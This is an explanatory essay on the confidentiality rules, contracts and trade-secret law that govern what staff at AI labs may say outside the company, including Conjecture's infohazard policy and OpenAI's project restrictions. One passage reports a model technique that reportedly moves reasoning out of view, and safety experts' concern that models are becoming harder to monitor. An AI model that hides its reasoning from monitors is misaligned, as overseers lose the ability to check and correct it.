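# What AI Lab Staff May Say About Their Work Outside the Company

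## Why conversation is a security problem for AI labs

Frontier AI developers, or labs, are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and a few others. Their researchers go to the same conferences, are in the same group chats, and have friends and sometimes partners at rival labs. Each company limits what its staff may tell these people through employment contracts, internal policies, training courses, and approval procedures for papers and talks. Staff who break the rules can ultimately be dismissed.

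Much of the secrecy AI labs expect of their staff is ordinary corporate practice, and a drug company also expects its chemists to keep quiet. AI labs are unusual because a short remark can give away so much, and because some of what their staff know bears on the safety of people outside the company.

### Weights and algorithmic secrets

A lab has two kinds of technical assets worth stealing: model weights and algorithmic secrets. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, stored in a file that a thief can copy but that is far too large to recite. An algorithmic secret is an unpublished method or finding that makes models better or cheaper to train, such as a change to the network's design or a better way of cleaning data. A company can lock down the servers that hold its weights, but its methods are spread across code, slides, chat logs and people's memories.

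*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, observes that some methods can be explained in a few sentences of ordinary conversation. Experts at the report's workshop thought that even an idea as important as the attention mechanism of the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, could leak through "a casual conversation at a party". Other methods are too large to pass on this way, such as a custom training pipeline, which can run to tens of thousands of lines of code. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues see no strong link between how valuable a method is and how easy it is to defend.

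Often the listener needs only the result, not the method. News that an expensive approach worked, or failed, spares a rival the expense of testing it. In autumn 1940, the physicist Enrico Fermi finished measurements suggesting that graphite would work for slowing neutrons in a chain reaction. His colleague Leo Szilard pressed him not to publish, and Fermi reluctantly agreed. Early the next year, Walther Bothe in Heidelberg made a similar measurement, got it wrong and concluded that graphite was unsuitable. The Germans had no published figure to check his against, and their project turned to heavy water. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, retells the story in "Lock Down the Labs", a chapter of his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, and argues that this wrong turn doomed the German bomb. That is a strong claim to base on one measurement, but a German physicist who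 overheard that graphite worked would have had good reason to measure again.

The two assets are also useful to a thief in different ways. Someone who steals weights immediately gets one working model, while someone who learns a method has nothing to run but can use it in every model they train from then on. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of a model's answers steer its further training. A rival who learned of it before publication would have gained a way to make all its later models more useful.

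RAND uses an estimate that, between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months, a nearly threefold reduction each year. Aschenbrenner estimated in Situational Awareness that keeping such methods secret for a few years could be worth a ten- to hundredfold increase in computing power. By comparison, he thought US export controls on chips had raised the cost of computing for Chinese labs perhaps threefold.

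Aschenbrenner's figure is a forecast, made while he was campaigning for tighter security, and there are reasons to discount it. A training recipe is of little use to anyone without the chips, data and engineers to carry it out. Some methods give a lab an advantage for only weeks before another lab finds them too. A remark at a party is also much more likely to reveal the basic idea behind a method than the details that make it work, which Aschenbrenner himself guessed only dozens of people at a given lab need to know. He also thought labs could protect their secrets. People at quantitative trading firms had told him that an hour's talk with a competitor could wipe out their firm's advantage, yet those firms keep it.

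Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that governments can control computing hardware because it is physical and comes from very few suppliers. Data, algorithms and trained models are harder to control because they are easy to share, and whoever shares them still has them afterwards. A method that can be explained in one sentence is probably about the hardest of these to keep secret.

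What is known about how secrets leave AI labs comes more from expert judgement than from documented cases. In 2025, RAND consulted 20 experts in security and AI research, ten of them at a workshop in San Francisco. The participants consistently ranked human intelligence, meaning theft that works through people rather than machines, as the top threat. It includes bribery, planted job candidates and elicitation, in which someone steers a friendly technical chat towards the information they want without the researcher noticing. AI researchers are promising targets because their culture prizes open discussion and because they may not know which details their employer considers secret. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite real cases for many other routes, including a US indictment of a man who uploaded a technology firm's files and left to start a company. They cite none for elicitation, but conversations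 leave no log, so the lack of cases is little evidence of whether it happens.

### From open publication to reticence

The problem hardly arose for a long time because researchers published their work. Company staff described the transformer and learning from human feedback in open papers in 2017, and in 2020 they described the "scaling laws" that relate a model's performance to its size, data and computing. RAND now lists all of these as examples of algorithmic insights. In June 2024 Aschenbrenner wrote that everything had been public until a couple of years earlier, but that the leading labs had since stopped publishing their advances. According to The Washington Times (2024), Google DeepMind told US lawmakers in 2023 that it was rethinking how it published and shared its work because it was concerned about China's use of it. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*,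 attribute the decline in publishing to commercial interests. The change is not complete, since DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, described the methods behind its V3 and R1 models in public reports around the start of 2025.

Staff habits seem to have changed more slowly than publication practices. Gladstone AI, a firm that advises US agencies, interviewed insiders at the leading labs and told The Washington Times that some staff took their laptops to the nearest Starbucks to work. It also relayed a second-hand story that one lab's security official was not worried about Chinese theft because no Chinese model resembling the lab's own had yet appeared. Aschenbrenner complained in Situational Awareness that thousands of people had access to the most important secrets and that "people gabber at parties in SF". He called the protection of algorithmic secrets "vastly underrated".

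Barnett and Scher, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extinction risk from AI, judged the protection of methods "likely more neglected" than the protection of weights. RAND's publication dates are consistent with that judgment. It published a report on securing weights in 2024 but did not publish one on securing methods until July 2026. RAND describes the later report as the first systematic roadmap for the task.

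Both accounts are anecdotal and more than two years old. Gladstone named no labs, and Aschenbrenner had recently lost his job at OpenAI. Not everyone who follows the subject wants the labs to impose strict controls. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, warns in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* that if companies restrict access to information about models and algorithms, fewer people will look at each research problem and progress may slow. He also notes that people move between companies all the time and bring secrets with them, which rules about conversation won't prevent.

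### What staff know, and who is listening

Methods are only part of what an employee can give away. Brundage's list of things a lab must protect also has product plans, customer data and code on it. For rules about speech, four kinds of information matter most:

- Research methods, including results that show what works and what doesn't.
- Product and business plans, such as launch dates, prices, customers and deals for chips.
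- Security details: how the company guards its systems, and where the guard is thin.
- Safety findings and incidents, meaning what the company has learned about how its models misbehave and what happened when something went wrong.

The listener may be a rival's employee, an academic, a friend or partner, a journalist or a regulator. The listener may also be an outside evaluator, an independent organisation such as METR or Apollo Research that tests a developer's models or safety practices. How strong the case for silence is depends on both the information and the listener.

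The risk is greatest when a researcher describes a method to a researcher at a rival lab, who has the chips, data and colleagues to try it next week. Academics usually have far fewer resources to try it, so the direct loss is small. But they publish and take jobs in industry, so they can pass on a method they can't use themselves. With a friend outside the field, almost all the risk comes from whom the friend might repeat it to.

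Plans become less sensitive with time. A launch date is useful to a competitor or a journalist only until the launch, and telling a spouse who needs to book a holiday does almost no harm. Staff should share security details with almost nobody, because they can't know which listener will pass them to a thief, and few listeners have any use for them. The exception is someone whose job is to check the defences, such as an evaluator who can't test a monitoring system without learning how it works.

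When the information is a safety finding, much of the argument favors sharing it. If one lab discovers that a training method teaches models to hide their reasoning, every lab that uses the method runs the same risk, and a rival's safety team is among the people who most need to know. Mikita Balesni, one of three safety staff whom OpenAI dismissed in autumn 2026, had worked on commitments between companies to keep their models open to monitoring. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter of October 2026, Korbak, Wang and Balesni describe this as an effort that "can only succeed through extensive communication with external parties". A regulator may also need the information in order to act, and the law protects some reports to authorities whatever the contract says. The company has a motive for silence that the public does not share, since the finding may embarrass it. Disclosure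 to journalists is harder to judge, because publicity can push a company to deal with a danger it would rather leave alone but also informs every competitor at the same time.

The four kinds also overlap. In early September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a new technique had improved the performance of OpenAI's forthcoming Astra model and would also make the model show less of its "thinking". The technique is reportedly called "recurrent depth". A network with this design passes its work through the same layers repeatedly before it writes anything, so more of the reasoning can happen where nobody can read it. *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses* (Kahn, 2026) described safety experts' worry that this was a step towards models with opaque reasoning. OpenAI's chief scientist replied that the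 company was committed to keeping its models' written reasoning interpretable.

If the reports were right, a competitor could learn from the two-word phrase where OpenAI had found a performance gain, and a safety researcher could learn from it that a leading model was getting harder to monitor. Under a rule that forbids discussing methods but permits discussing safety, an employee would not know whether they could use the phrase.

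### Written policy and working norm

A company's written policy, set out in its contracts, handbook or training, can differ from its working norm, which is what colleagues do and managers tolerate. Suppose a policy requires approval before anyone sends an internal document outside the company, but everyone on a team sends drafts to friends at other organisations for comment and the manager thanks them for the feedback. A new employee will pick up the norm within weeks, but the company can still enforce the policy whenever it likes. Sending a draft may then be both a violation and normal practice, so two people who describe it in these different ways may both be telling the truth.

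Woo and Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* that OpenAI dismissed two researchers in 2024 for alleged leaking. One of them, Aschenbrenner, had shared a document on safety and security with outside researchers. He called this "totally normal at OpenAI at the time" in an interview recounted in Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*.

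In 2026 the company again appealed to policy, saying its three safety staff had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to a statement quoted in Forlini (2026), *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*. Korbak and colleagues replied that they had acted "within the working norms of the time" and that internal policies for part of the work "were being developed in real time". They also maintain that Tomek Korbak made every effort to follow the policies then in place, so the dispute is not purely about norms.

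It is hard to find out after the event what the norms were. The people who could describe them either still work at the company, and have reason to be careful, or have left it on bad terms. The written policies would settle part of the question, but the labs keep most of their rules on staff speech private, and OpenAI had not disclosed its specific reasons for the dismissals when Forlini wrote. Even RAND, which sought comments from attendees of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says only that most frontier developers "might already be implementing" the basic security measures. Outsiders have to rely on the contracts and policies that have come to light, company statements, press reports and the allegations of former staff. The staff may not know the rules much better themselves. In their letter, Korbak and colleagues ask OpenAI, among other things, to set out clearly how its employees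 may work with outside safety organisations.

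## The contracts and trade-secret law behind the rules

A lab's rules about talks and group chats rest largely on the employment agreement that new researchers sign before reading any policy. Frontier labs do not publish these agreements. Part of Google's is public because current and former employees challenged it in a California court, and *Beyond Trade Secrecy*, a 2024 article by the American law professors Hrdy and Seaman, quotes the main terms. Staff must hold Google's confidential information "in the strictest confidence" during the job and after it. The definition covers "any information in any form that relates to Google or Google's business", unless it is generally known, which read literally includes office seating plans as well as model training methods.

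The court considered this general staff agreement in January 2022. Google may have rewritten it since, and other labs may word theirs differently, but the basic structure is ordinary for an American employer.

### What a new employee signs

In the confidentiality clause, the employee usually promises not to disclose the information and not to use it for anyone else's benefit. The name "non-disclosure agreement" refers only to the first promise, but the second matters most once the employee has left. An engineer who never mentions the old employer, but sets up a new lab's training run the way the old lab did, is using a great deal of the old lab's information while disclosing little of it. Google's agreement contains both promises. Staff need written authorization to tell a third party anything confidential, and may use confidential information only in their work for Google.

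A second clause, the invention assignment, gives the company ownership of what the employee invents on the job, so a researcher can't treat an idea as theirs to discuss just because they thought of it. California exempts inventions that employees make entirely on their own time and with their own equipment, unless the inventions relate to the employer's business. A training technique that a lab researcher thinks of on a weekend usually does relate to that business, so the exemption usually won't cover it.

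Other duties begin or continue when the employee leaves. The confidentiality promise normally has no end date. *Protecting Trade Secrets in the AI Sector* (Counihan, Damm and Solowiejczyk) advises AI companies to recover a departing employee's devices, check the security logs and require a sworn exit certification. It also advises the next employer to have new staff certify that they have brought no confidential material. Some companies add a noncompete, which bars the employee from working for a rival for a set time, or a non-disparagement agreement, which forbids criticism of the company.

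### The test for a trade secret

A company that sues a former employee over information usually makes two claims, one for breach of the agreement and one for misappropriation of a trade secret. The contract claim is easier to make because the company wrote the definition of "confidential", but a contract generally binds only the people who signed it. A trade-secret claim can also be brought against a rival that received the information. It offers larger damages and a better chance of recovering legal fees, and misappropriation can in some cases lead to criminal penalties. But the company has to show that the information meets the legal definition of a trade secret.

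The federal version of that test is in the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016. It has four parts:

- There must be information of a business, scientific or technical kind. The Act's list is very wide and includes methods, designs, processes and code, whether or not anyone has written them down.
- The owner must have taken "reasonable measures" to keep it secret.
- It must not be generally known to people who could profit from it, and they must not be able to work it out readily by proper means, such as reading the published literature.
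- It must have actual or potential economic value because it is secret.

Most of a lab's unpublished methods would easily pass the first and last parts. The third is less certain because several groups often reach the same idea within months of each other. Even if a technique has been published in an academic paper, the knowledge that it improves a frontier model may not have been, and that knowledge could still qualify as a trade secret.

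Misappropriation includes disclosing or using a trade secret without consent when the person knows, or has reason to know, that they owe a duty to protect it. A signed confidentiality agreement is the easiest way to prove that duty. The listener can be liable too. If a researcher at a party explains an unpublished method to someone from a rival lab, the listener has no contractual duty to the first lab. But they probably have reason to know that the speaker was not free to share the method, and if they use it at work, the rival lab may be sued.

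### What loose talk does to the claim

The second part of the test, reasonable measures, gives a company a legal reason to care about staff habits as well as leaks. Hrdy and Seaman explain that the measures must be reasonable given what they cost and what they achieve, and that confidentiality agreements count as evidence of them. Courts do not demand perfect security. Training courses, access limits and approval rules can also serve as evidence. A company that can show it told staff what to protect, and acted when they didn't, is in a better position than one that has only a strict contract.

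One careless remark is unlikely to destroy a trade secret, because the method is still not generally known if the listener forgets it or keeps it quiet. But if word spreads through the field, the secret is gone, and no court can restore it. The company may still win damages from whoever misused it. Under the uniform act that most US states have adopted, a judge can also continue to bar the wrongdoer from using the method for a while after the secret is out, to cancel the head start they gained. Labs that learned the method innocently can go on using it.

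Tolerating careless talk may do wider damage by weakening a lab's trade-secret claims. Suppose managers know that researchers regularly discuss unreleased training methods with friends at other companies, and do nothing. If the lab sues an engineer years later for copying its files, the engineer's lawyers will ask how its secrecy measures were reasonable when it let staff discuss the same methods with outsiders. Dismissed employees can also point to this gap between written policy and actual practice in their own defence.

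That gives a company a motive to act on a careless remark even when it did no harm. It is harder to say how strong the motive is in practice, because the law requires only reasonable measures. A warning or better training is also a measure, so a company seldom has to dismiss anyone to meet the standard, and one that says it had no choice is claiming more than the law supports.

An agreement that labels everything secret is also weaker evidence of reasonable precautions than it looks. Hrdy and Seaman argue that a clause covering nearly everything employees learn should not count as a reasonable precaution, because employees can't tell from it which information is protected. They acknowledge that courts often accept such clauses.

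### What a researcher may take to the next job

American courts have added a limit not spelled out in the Act's definition, which is that an employee's general knowledge, skill and experience cannot be a trade secret, even if acquired at the employer's expense. This rule is hard to apply to research, where much of a person's skill consists of remembering the results of earlier work.

Suppose a researcher spends three months testing a new way of routing work between the parts of a network. It helps in small models, but the gain vanishes in an expensive large run, and the lab drops the idea. She then joins a rival and takes no files with her.

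The failure can be a trade secret, because the definition doesn't require the information to describe something that works. The result was expensive to obtain, nobody outside the lab knows it, and a rival that learned it could skip the same run. Carrying it only in her memory makes no difference. Hrdy and Seaman quote a court's remark that an employee who has memorised Coca-Cola's formula is not free to pass it to PepsiCo. If she tells her new team that her old lab tried the scheme at full scale and it failed, she has disclosed the secret.

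She has also learned to distrust gains that appear only in small models, to design a test that exposes them and needs little compute, and to recognise a training run going wrong. She can use all of this in the new job, because any good researcher picks up such judgement over several years and a law against using it would prevent her from working.

Her position is more awkward if her new colleagues propose the same routing scheme and ask what she thinks. One definition of "use" that courts apply includes "relying on the trade secret to assist or accelerate research or development". If she argues against the scheme because she remembers the large run, she is arguably doing that. If she says that such schemes often fail to scale, she is drawing on general experience, but she also remembers the result, and neither she nor a court could say with confidence which of the two led to her answer. If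 she says she can't discuss it, her colleagues may still infer most of what they wanted to know.

A federal judge hearing a dispute between the self-driving car company Waymo and Uber asked whether a departing employee was supposed to get "a frontal lobotomy" before the next job. Charles Tait Graves, a legal scholar whom Hrdy and Seaman cite, has criticised the law of "negative knowledge", or knowledge of what doesn't work, and argues that courts should carefully separate using a secret from merely possessing it. That distinction would protect a researcher who knew that a run had failed at her old lab and kept quiet about it at her new one. The safest course for her is to stay out of the decision and let the new lab repeat the failed run, which wastes computing but keeps her clear of a lawsuit.

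If a third lab then publishes the same failure, it is no longer a trade secret, but her contract may still require her to keep it confidential. Many agreements exclude information that has become public, but Hrdy and Seaman found that nearly 40% of the agreements they studied had no exclusions at all.

### When confidentiality works like a noncompete

Courts have long examined noncompetes closely because they stop people from working, but have treated confidentiality agreements as harmless by comparison. Hrdy and Seaman think many confidentiality agreements are harmful too. If an agreement forbids someone to use nearly everything they learned in a job, they can't do similar work elsewhere without breaking it, even if it isn't called a noncompete.

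They examined 446 agreements that had come to light in federal trade-secret lawsuits from the year after the Act took effect. Of these:

| Term of the agreement | Share |
|---|---|
| Covers "confidential" information, whether or not it also names trade secrets | 97% |
| Forbids use as well as disclosure | 88% |
| Has no time limit | 93% |
| Excludes the employee's general skill, knowledge and experience | 4% |
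| Provides for a court order against an employee in breach | 79% |

The sample contains only agreements that were litigated, a bias Hrdy and Seaman acknowledge. They also drew it from an earlier collection of noncompetes, so it may over-represent employers who like tight restrictions. It dates from 2016 and 2017, before Anthropic existed. The sample is decent evidence that broad clauses are common among companies that sue, but little evidence of how any particular lab words its contracts.

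A confidentiality clause can give an employer protection that a noncompete does not. In *Structural Dynamics*, a 1975 Michigan case, an engineering software company sued former employees who had begun competing with it. The court found that they had taken no trade secrets, only skill and knowledge, and that their noncompetes were unenforceable. It still held that they had broken their confidentiality agreements, and it awarded the company an injunction and three years of royalties. Hrdy and Seaman call the case extreme and say that most courts would not go so far.

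California has moved the other way. In *Brown v. TGS Management* (2020), a securities trader challenged an agreement that treated as confidential almost any information "used or usable in" the business of trading. The company pointed out that the agreement excluded whatever was generally known in the industry, but the appeals court thought this did not help the trader, because his specialty, statistical arbitrage, makes money only if its methods are not generally known. The court held that the confidentiality terms barred him from his profession for life and were void.

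An AI researcher could make much the same argument. Senior researchers are valuable to a lab largely for knowledge that is not in textbooks, so an exception for public information leaves out most of what they need. In *Doe v. Google*, the trial court followed *Brown* and held that Google's definition also worked as a noncompete. Google had argued that its agreement did not expressly bar staff from using or describing their skills and experience. The court answered that the restriction could be implicit, and that the agreement in effect stopped employees from telling prospective employers what they had learned to do. Hrdy herself, on the legal blog Written Description (2023), called the opinion "quite extreme" even among the cases she and Seaman had reviewed. As a trial court's decision, it also does not bind other courts.

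Employers have a reasonable case for broad wording. According to *Loosening the Confidentiality Straitjacket* (2026), a student article in a law review, the traditional defence is that companies need these agreements to protect valuable proprietary information. Some information worth protecting might fail the trade-secret test. For example, a lab could struggle to prove that a list of who works on which project has economic value, even though a recruiter or a spy would want it. The ban on use also has a purpose, since Hrdy and Seaman accept that it is very hard to keep information from leaking if other people are free to use it. And an employee at a dinner would find it hard to judge whether a detail meets a four-part legal test, but could follow the rule "If it isn't public, don't say it."

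In their law review article, Hrdy and Seaman reply that other areas of law already protect most of the information that matters most, so courts could narrow these agreements with little harm to business. They would have courts presume that an agreement that goes beyond trade secrets is unenforceable, but enforce it if the employer proves that the restriction protects something really secret and does not work as a noncompete.

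Their argument is strongest on what people may use after they leave. It is much weaker against a rule that stops current staff from telling friends about an unreleased model, since nobody's career depends on doing that. Job interviews fall in between, because a candidate has to describe past work convincingly to a rival while still barred from discussing most of it. The Google ruling suggests that, in California at least, an employer can't ban all such discussion.

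### California and London

California's treatment of these clauses follows from its older rule on noncompetes. Section 16600 of the state's Business and Professions Code voids any contract term that keeps a person out of a lawful line of work, with a few exceptions such as the sale of a company, so a researcher in San Francisco can leave one lab and immediately join its closest competitor.

A California employer also cannot stop an employee from joining a competitor by arguing that the employee will inevitably disclose trade secrets. In 1995, a federal appeals court in Chicago accepted that argument when it upheld an order against a PepsiCo manager who was moving to Quaker, on the theory that he would inevitably disclose PepsiCo's plans for its sports drinks. A California appeals court rejected the theory in 2002, reasoning that such an order amounts to a noncompete imposed after the fact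 without the employee's consent.

English courts will enforce a noncompete if it goes no further than is reasonable to protect a legitimate business interest, and London-based Google DeepMind has used them. According to TechSpot, individual contributors on projects such as the Gemini models often face six-month restrictions, and senior researchers may face a year. Some are on "garden leave" during that time, with full pay but no right to work elsewhere. Google told Business Insider that its contracts were in line with market standards and that it used noncompetes "selectively to protect our legitimate interests".

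Staff have complained about the length. TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules* repeats a former DeepMind employee's remark: "Who wants to sign you for starting in a year? That's forever in AI." The speed of the field is also why the clause works. After a year of garden leave, a researcher still knows a good deal, but a rival will have already discovered some of it and moved past some of the rest.

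Despite the restrictions, many people who leave DeepMind eventually join its competitors. Fortune's *Google DeepMind losing talent to rival AI labs, startups, new data show* (2026) reports figures from the research firm Zeki on where researchers and advanced engineers who left in the previous 12 months went, with 25% going to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. These figures cover all of DeepMind, including staff who may have had no noncompete, so they can't show whether the clauses deterred anyone.

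Employers also like noncompetes because they avoid messy litigation over whether someone broke a promise of confidentiality, according to IPWatchdog's *The New Challenge to Employee Confidentiality Agreements* (2023). But a noncompete also blocks people who would have kept that promise. It stops people from working for a rival but not from talking to its staff, so a lab in London still needs its confidentiality clause while the researcher is on leave.

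Once the researcher leaves, a lab in California has to rely on that clause and on trade-secret law. To win in court, it must identify the secret and show that the researcher disclosed or used it. An investigator can find traces of copied files, but usually not of a conversation at a new job. The lab therefore has more reason to act beforehand, by limiting what each person learns and by watching those who seem likely to leave. Counihan and colleagues recommend closer monitoring of valuable employees who are selling shares, interviewing elsewhere or hinting at resignation. After *Brown*, the lab also has a reason to tell its staff fairly precisely what it considers secret, because a California court may refuse to enforce a clause that covers everything.

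## Sorting information, limiting who holds it and training staff

A lab can't tell its staff precisely what is secret until someone has sorted the information. Sorting means giving each project or document a label that determines who may know about it. The usual principle is need-to-know, which means that information goes only to people whose work requires it. Staff also have to learn the labels well enough to apply them during a conversation.

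The frontier labs keep most of their rules on this private. Conjecture (2022), a much smaller London startup that did AI safety research, published its *Internal Infohazard Policy* on 29 July 2022, leaving out only the details of its computer security. An infohazard is information that does harm by spreading.

### Conjecture's infohazard policy

Conjecture's policy is much narrower than Google's definition of confidential information. It covers only information that could make AI systems more capable, and it explicitly excludes anything that would merely embarrass the company. Conjecture worried that its safety research would turn up ways to build artificial general intelligence sooner, and that less careful companies would use them. Its list of presumed infohazards begins with code, techniques and theories for training networks faster. Under the last two items, staff may not reveal that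 Conjecture uses a published technique for faster training, or even that it is interested in one, because that would draw attention to the technique.

At Conjecture, every project is secret, private or public. A secret project has a written list of the individuals who may know about it, and everything related to it is secret unless its members have agreed in writing on an exception. Private information may be shared with certain groups, such as the whole company or another safety organisation, but Conjecture acknowledges that the boundaries of these groups are unclear and tells staff to use the label sparingly. Public information may be shared with anyone. Conjecture labels whole projects where possible, because people can keep track of one secret more easily than a hundred. As a result, some harmless details also become secret.

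When a project starts, its leader chooses the label together with an "appointed infohazard coordinator", who has access to every secret and private project. At Conjecture the coordinator was Connor Leahy, the chief executive. Anyone could ask for a project to be secret, and Leahy had to justify a refusal. Any project that could conceivably improve AI capabilities was supposed to start as secret.

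Lifting secrecy is much harder. A secret project becomes private only if all its members and the coordinator agree. To make private information public, all the members must agree and a strong majority of trusted outsiders must approve. A commenter on Conjecture's post noted that the more people know a secret, the harder it is to loosen the restrictions on it, because each of them has a veto.

To share a secret with someone new, a member first discusses the person with the project leader, then tells everyone else on the list and gives them a chance to object. If anyone objects, the coordinator decides. The coordinator can also refuse when nobody objects, but is supposed to do so only on the basis of private information about why adding the person would be a bad idea. Where possible, staff should pass on secret and private information by word of mouth rather than in messages or documents.

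Conjecture asked employees and interns to sign confidentiality agreements that repeated the policy. Anyone who broke it on purpose, including senior leaders, faced immediate dismissal. The company wanted staff to report mistakes quickly, and it promised not to fire anyone for raising a concern in good faith unless the disclosure was particularly egregious. The coordinator decided whether a disclosure was intentional, and everyone who knew the secret could observe the process. If Leahy were the suspect, his co-founder Gabriel Alfour would judge the case, possibly with outside reviewers.

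The wording is unclear about what must be intentional, and someone's job can depend on the answer. The penalty is for an "intentional violation", but the coordinator rules on whether "the sharing was intentional". A researcher may share a document on purpose because she sincerely believes the rules allow it, which is roughly how the researchers OpenAI dismissed have described their own conduct. She would be guilty only under the second wording, because she meant to share the document but not to break the rules. The preference for speech over writing would also leave the coordinator with few records to go on.

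Conjecture designed the policy to stop accidental leaks and left defence against spies to later policies. It limited what colleagues tell each other mainly because "trust does not scale". It published the text partly so others could hold it to account, and partly because it thought organisations with similar rules could talk to each other more freely.

Leahy, Black and colleagues (2022) reported in *Conjecture*, a retrospective from that November, that the policy bound all staff and that many people had praised it. However, no other organisation had publicly committed to anything similar, and they knew of only one that had done so privately. They did not say how the policy was working or whether anyone had broken it. A lightly edited version of the policy on the company's website, Conjecture's *Information Hazard Policy* (2022), omits the names of four researchers whom the company had been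 considering as trusted outsiders, but still refers to a list of "Trusted Sources". It is unclear whether that panel of outsiders ever existed. In March 2026 Leahy announced that Conjecture was closing.

### Restricted projects at OpenAI

Conjecture began with three founders and five employees, and one person could plausibly know all its secrets. A lab with thousands of staff needs another way to divide up its secrets. In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had introduced stricter controls on sensitive information and closer vetting of staff, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025). OpenAI calls its restrictions "information tenting". The company has been limiting who has access to sensitive information, such as new algorithms and products, and where they may discuss it, according to Wilkins's *Increasingly Paranoid OpenAI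 Has Installed Fingerprint Scanners and Airgapped Systems*.

One tent covered o1, a reasoning model that OpenAI developed in 2024 under the codename Strawberry. According to Maginative's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown*, only employees cleared for Strawberry could discuss it in shared office space. The strict rules made it hard for some staff to do their jobs. One person who knew the system told the Financial Times that "you either had everything or nothing". OpenAI has since refined the system. City AM's *OpenAI’s security crackdown signals new AI battle* adds that having to be "read in" to each project frustrated some teams and slowed collaboration.

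These rules cover conversations inside the company, but they probably affect what staff say outside it too. People who have to check whether a colleague is cleared before discussing work at the coffee machine get daily practice in noticing what they are about to say.

OpenAI's motive is less clear. The company had been strengthening its security since 2024 and moved faster after DeepSeek released a rival model in January 2025, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI clamps down on security after foreign spying threats*. DeepSeek had allegedly trained its model on the output of OpenAI's, a process known as distillation. But distillation requires only a model's answers, so keeping colleagues from discussing Strawberry would not prevent it. Wilkins suggests that OpenAI may also have been reacting to Meta, which was recruiting its developers with reported signing bonuses as high as nine figures. Tenting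 fits that threat better, because departing researchers can take with them only what they have learned.

All these articles draw on the same Financial Times report, which relied on unnamed people close to the company, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. They are also evidence only about OpenAI, and other labs may divide up their projects differently.

### Teaching staff the rule

Labels and access lists are of little use if a researcher forgets them while talking over a drink or, as RAND's experts worried, never knew which details were secret. A training course could help, particularly if it used real examples from the researcher's own work.

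Conjecture attached several practice scenarios to its policy. In one, a researcher at an informal meeting hears an exciting idea related to her secret project and worries that she won't get another chance to talk to the speaker. Conjecture advises her to say nothing about the project anyway. Adding someone to a secret takes time, and Conjecture calls the delay "a feature and not a bug". It does allow her to find out how far the other person has got with the idea. This looks much like the elicitation that RAND's experts feared, except that here the lab's own researcher is the one seeking information.

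In another scenario, someone realises after a conversation that he has said too much. He should tell the project leader and the coordinator before he goes back to his listeners, because asking them to keep quiet would show them that the idea was valuable.

Even this careful text could confuse a new employee. Under it, staff may tell others that they work on secret projects, but ideally nobody without a need to know should learn who works on them. Staff should be open about following a secrecy policy when someone asks directly, but should usually avoid implying that secrets exist. One commenter proposed that the company draft approved statements about its capabilities and have staff rehearse them. Colleagues could check in advance what these statements give away, which is hard to do during a conversation.

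Conjecture planned to discuss the policy with the whole company every quarter and to update the access lists at the same time. The policy does not include a test for staff.

There is much less evidence about training at the frontier labs. In a document on its security for government partners, OpenAI lists insider threats among the risks it will keep investing to address. Wilkins's account of the 2025 measures covers fingerprint scanners, restricted projects and computers cut off from the internet, but no courses. Neither source shows what confidentiality training OpenAI's researchers take, how often they take it or whether anyone tests them.

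The existence of a training course also wouldn't be strong evidence that training works. A lab has a legal reason to run one, as a reasonable measure to protect its secrets, even if everybody clicks through the slides without reading them. To find out whether the course worked, the lab would have to know how often staff accidentally revealed confidential information before and after it, which is difficult because most of these disclosures leave no trace.

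### How long a secret lasts

To support its case for need-to-know, Conjecture calculated the chance that 30 people would all keep the company's secrets. The chance is 74% if each person is 99% likely to keep them all, 21% if each is 95% likely, and 4% if each is 90% likely. Conjecture concluded that secrets shared with the whole company "will leak out". That conclusion is fair at 95% and 90%, but at 99% the secrets would probably be kept.

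The calculation does not include time. Suppose n people hold a secret and each has the same chance p of disclosing it in any month, whatever the others do. The probability that one person keeps it for a month is 1 − p. The secret survives t months only if all n people keep it every month, which has probability (1 − p)^(nt). The table uses invented numbers.

| People who hold the secret | Monthly chance that each discloses it | Months | Chance that it survives |
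|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.1% | 12 | 9% |
| 200 | 0.05% | 12 | 30% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 12 | 30% |
| 20 | 0.1% | 12 | 79% |
| 200 | 0.1% | 1 | 82% |

If 200 people know a secret, someone will probably leak it within a year, even if each person is very unlikely to talk. Halving the number of people who know it reduces the risk as much as making everyone twice as careful. But a lab can cut a list from 200 names to 20 in an afternoon, while training is very unlikely to make 200 people ten times as careful. How long the secret must last matters just as much, so a lab can safely tell far more people a launch date that must stay secret for a month than a method that must stay secret for years.

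With 2,000 holders, in line with the thousands Aschenbrenner complained of, and a monthly chance of 0.1%, somebody would talk about twice a month.

The same calculation supports Conjecture's advice to tell romantic partners nothing secret. Conjecture pointed out that anyone who makes an exception for their partner is asking every colleague to trust that partner, and has to trust every colleague's partner in return. If 20 holders each tell one equally discreet person, the chance that nobody leaks the secret during the year drops from 79% to 62%.

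The formula wrongly assumes that people leak independently. Colleagues share a manager, habits and often a mistaken belief that an idea is already public. Suppose a lab is equally likely to be one where nobody ever talks or one where each person has a 0.2% chance of talking each month. The average monthly chance per person is still 0.1%, but a secret with 200 holders now has about a 50% chance of lasting the year instead of 9%. Cutting the number of holders to 20 raises that to about 81%, a much smaller gain than the formula predicts. A lab with a good culture therefore loses little by sharing widely, but a lab may not know whether its culture is good.

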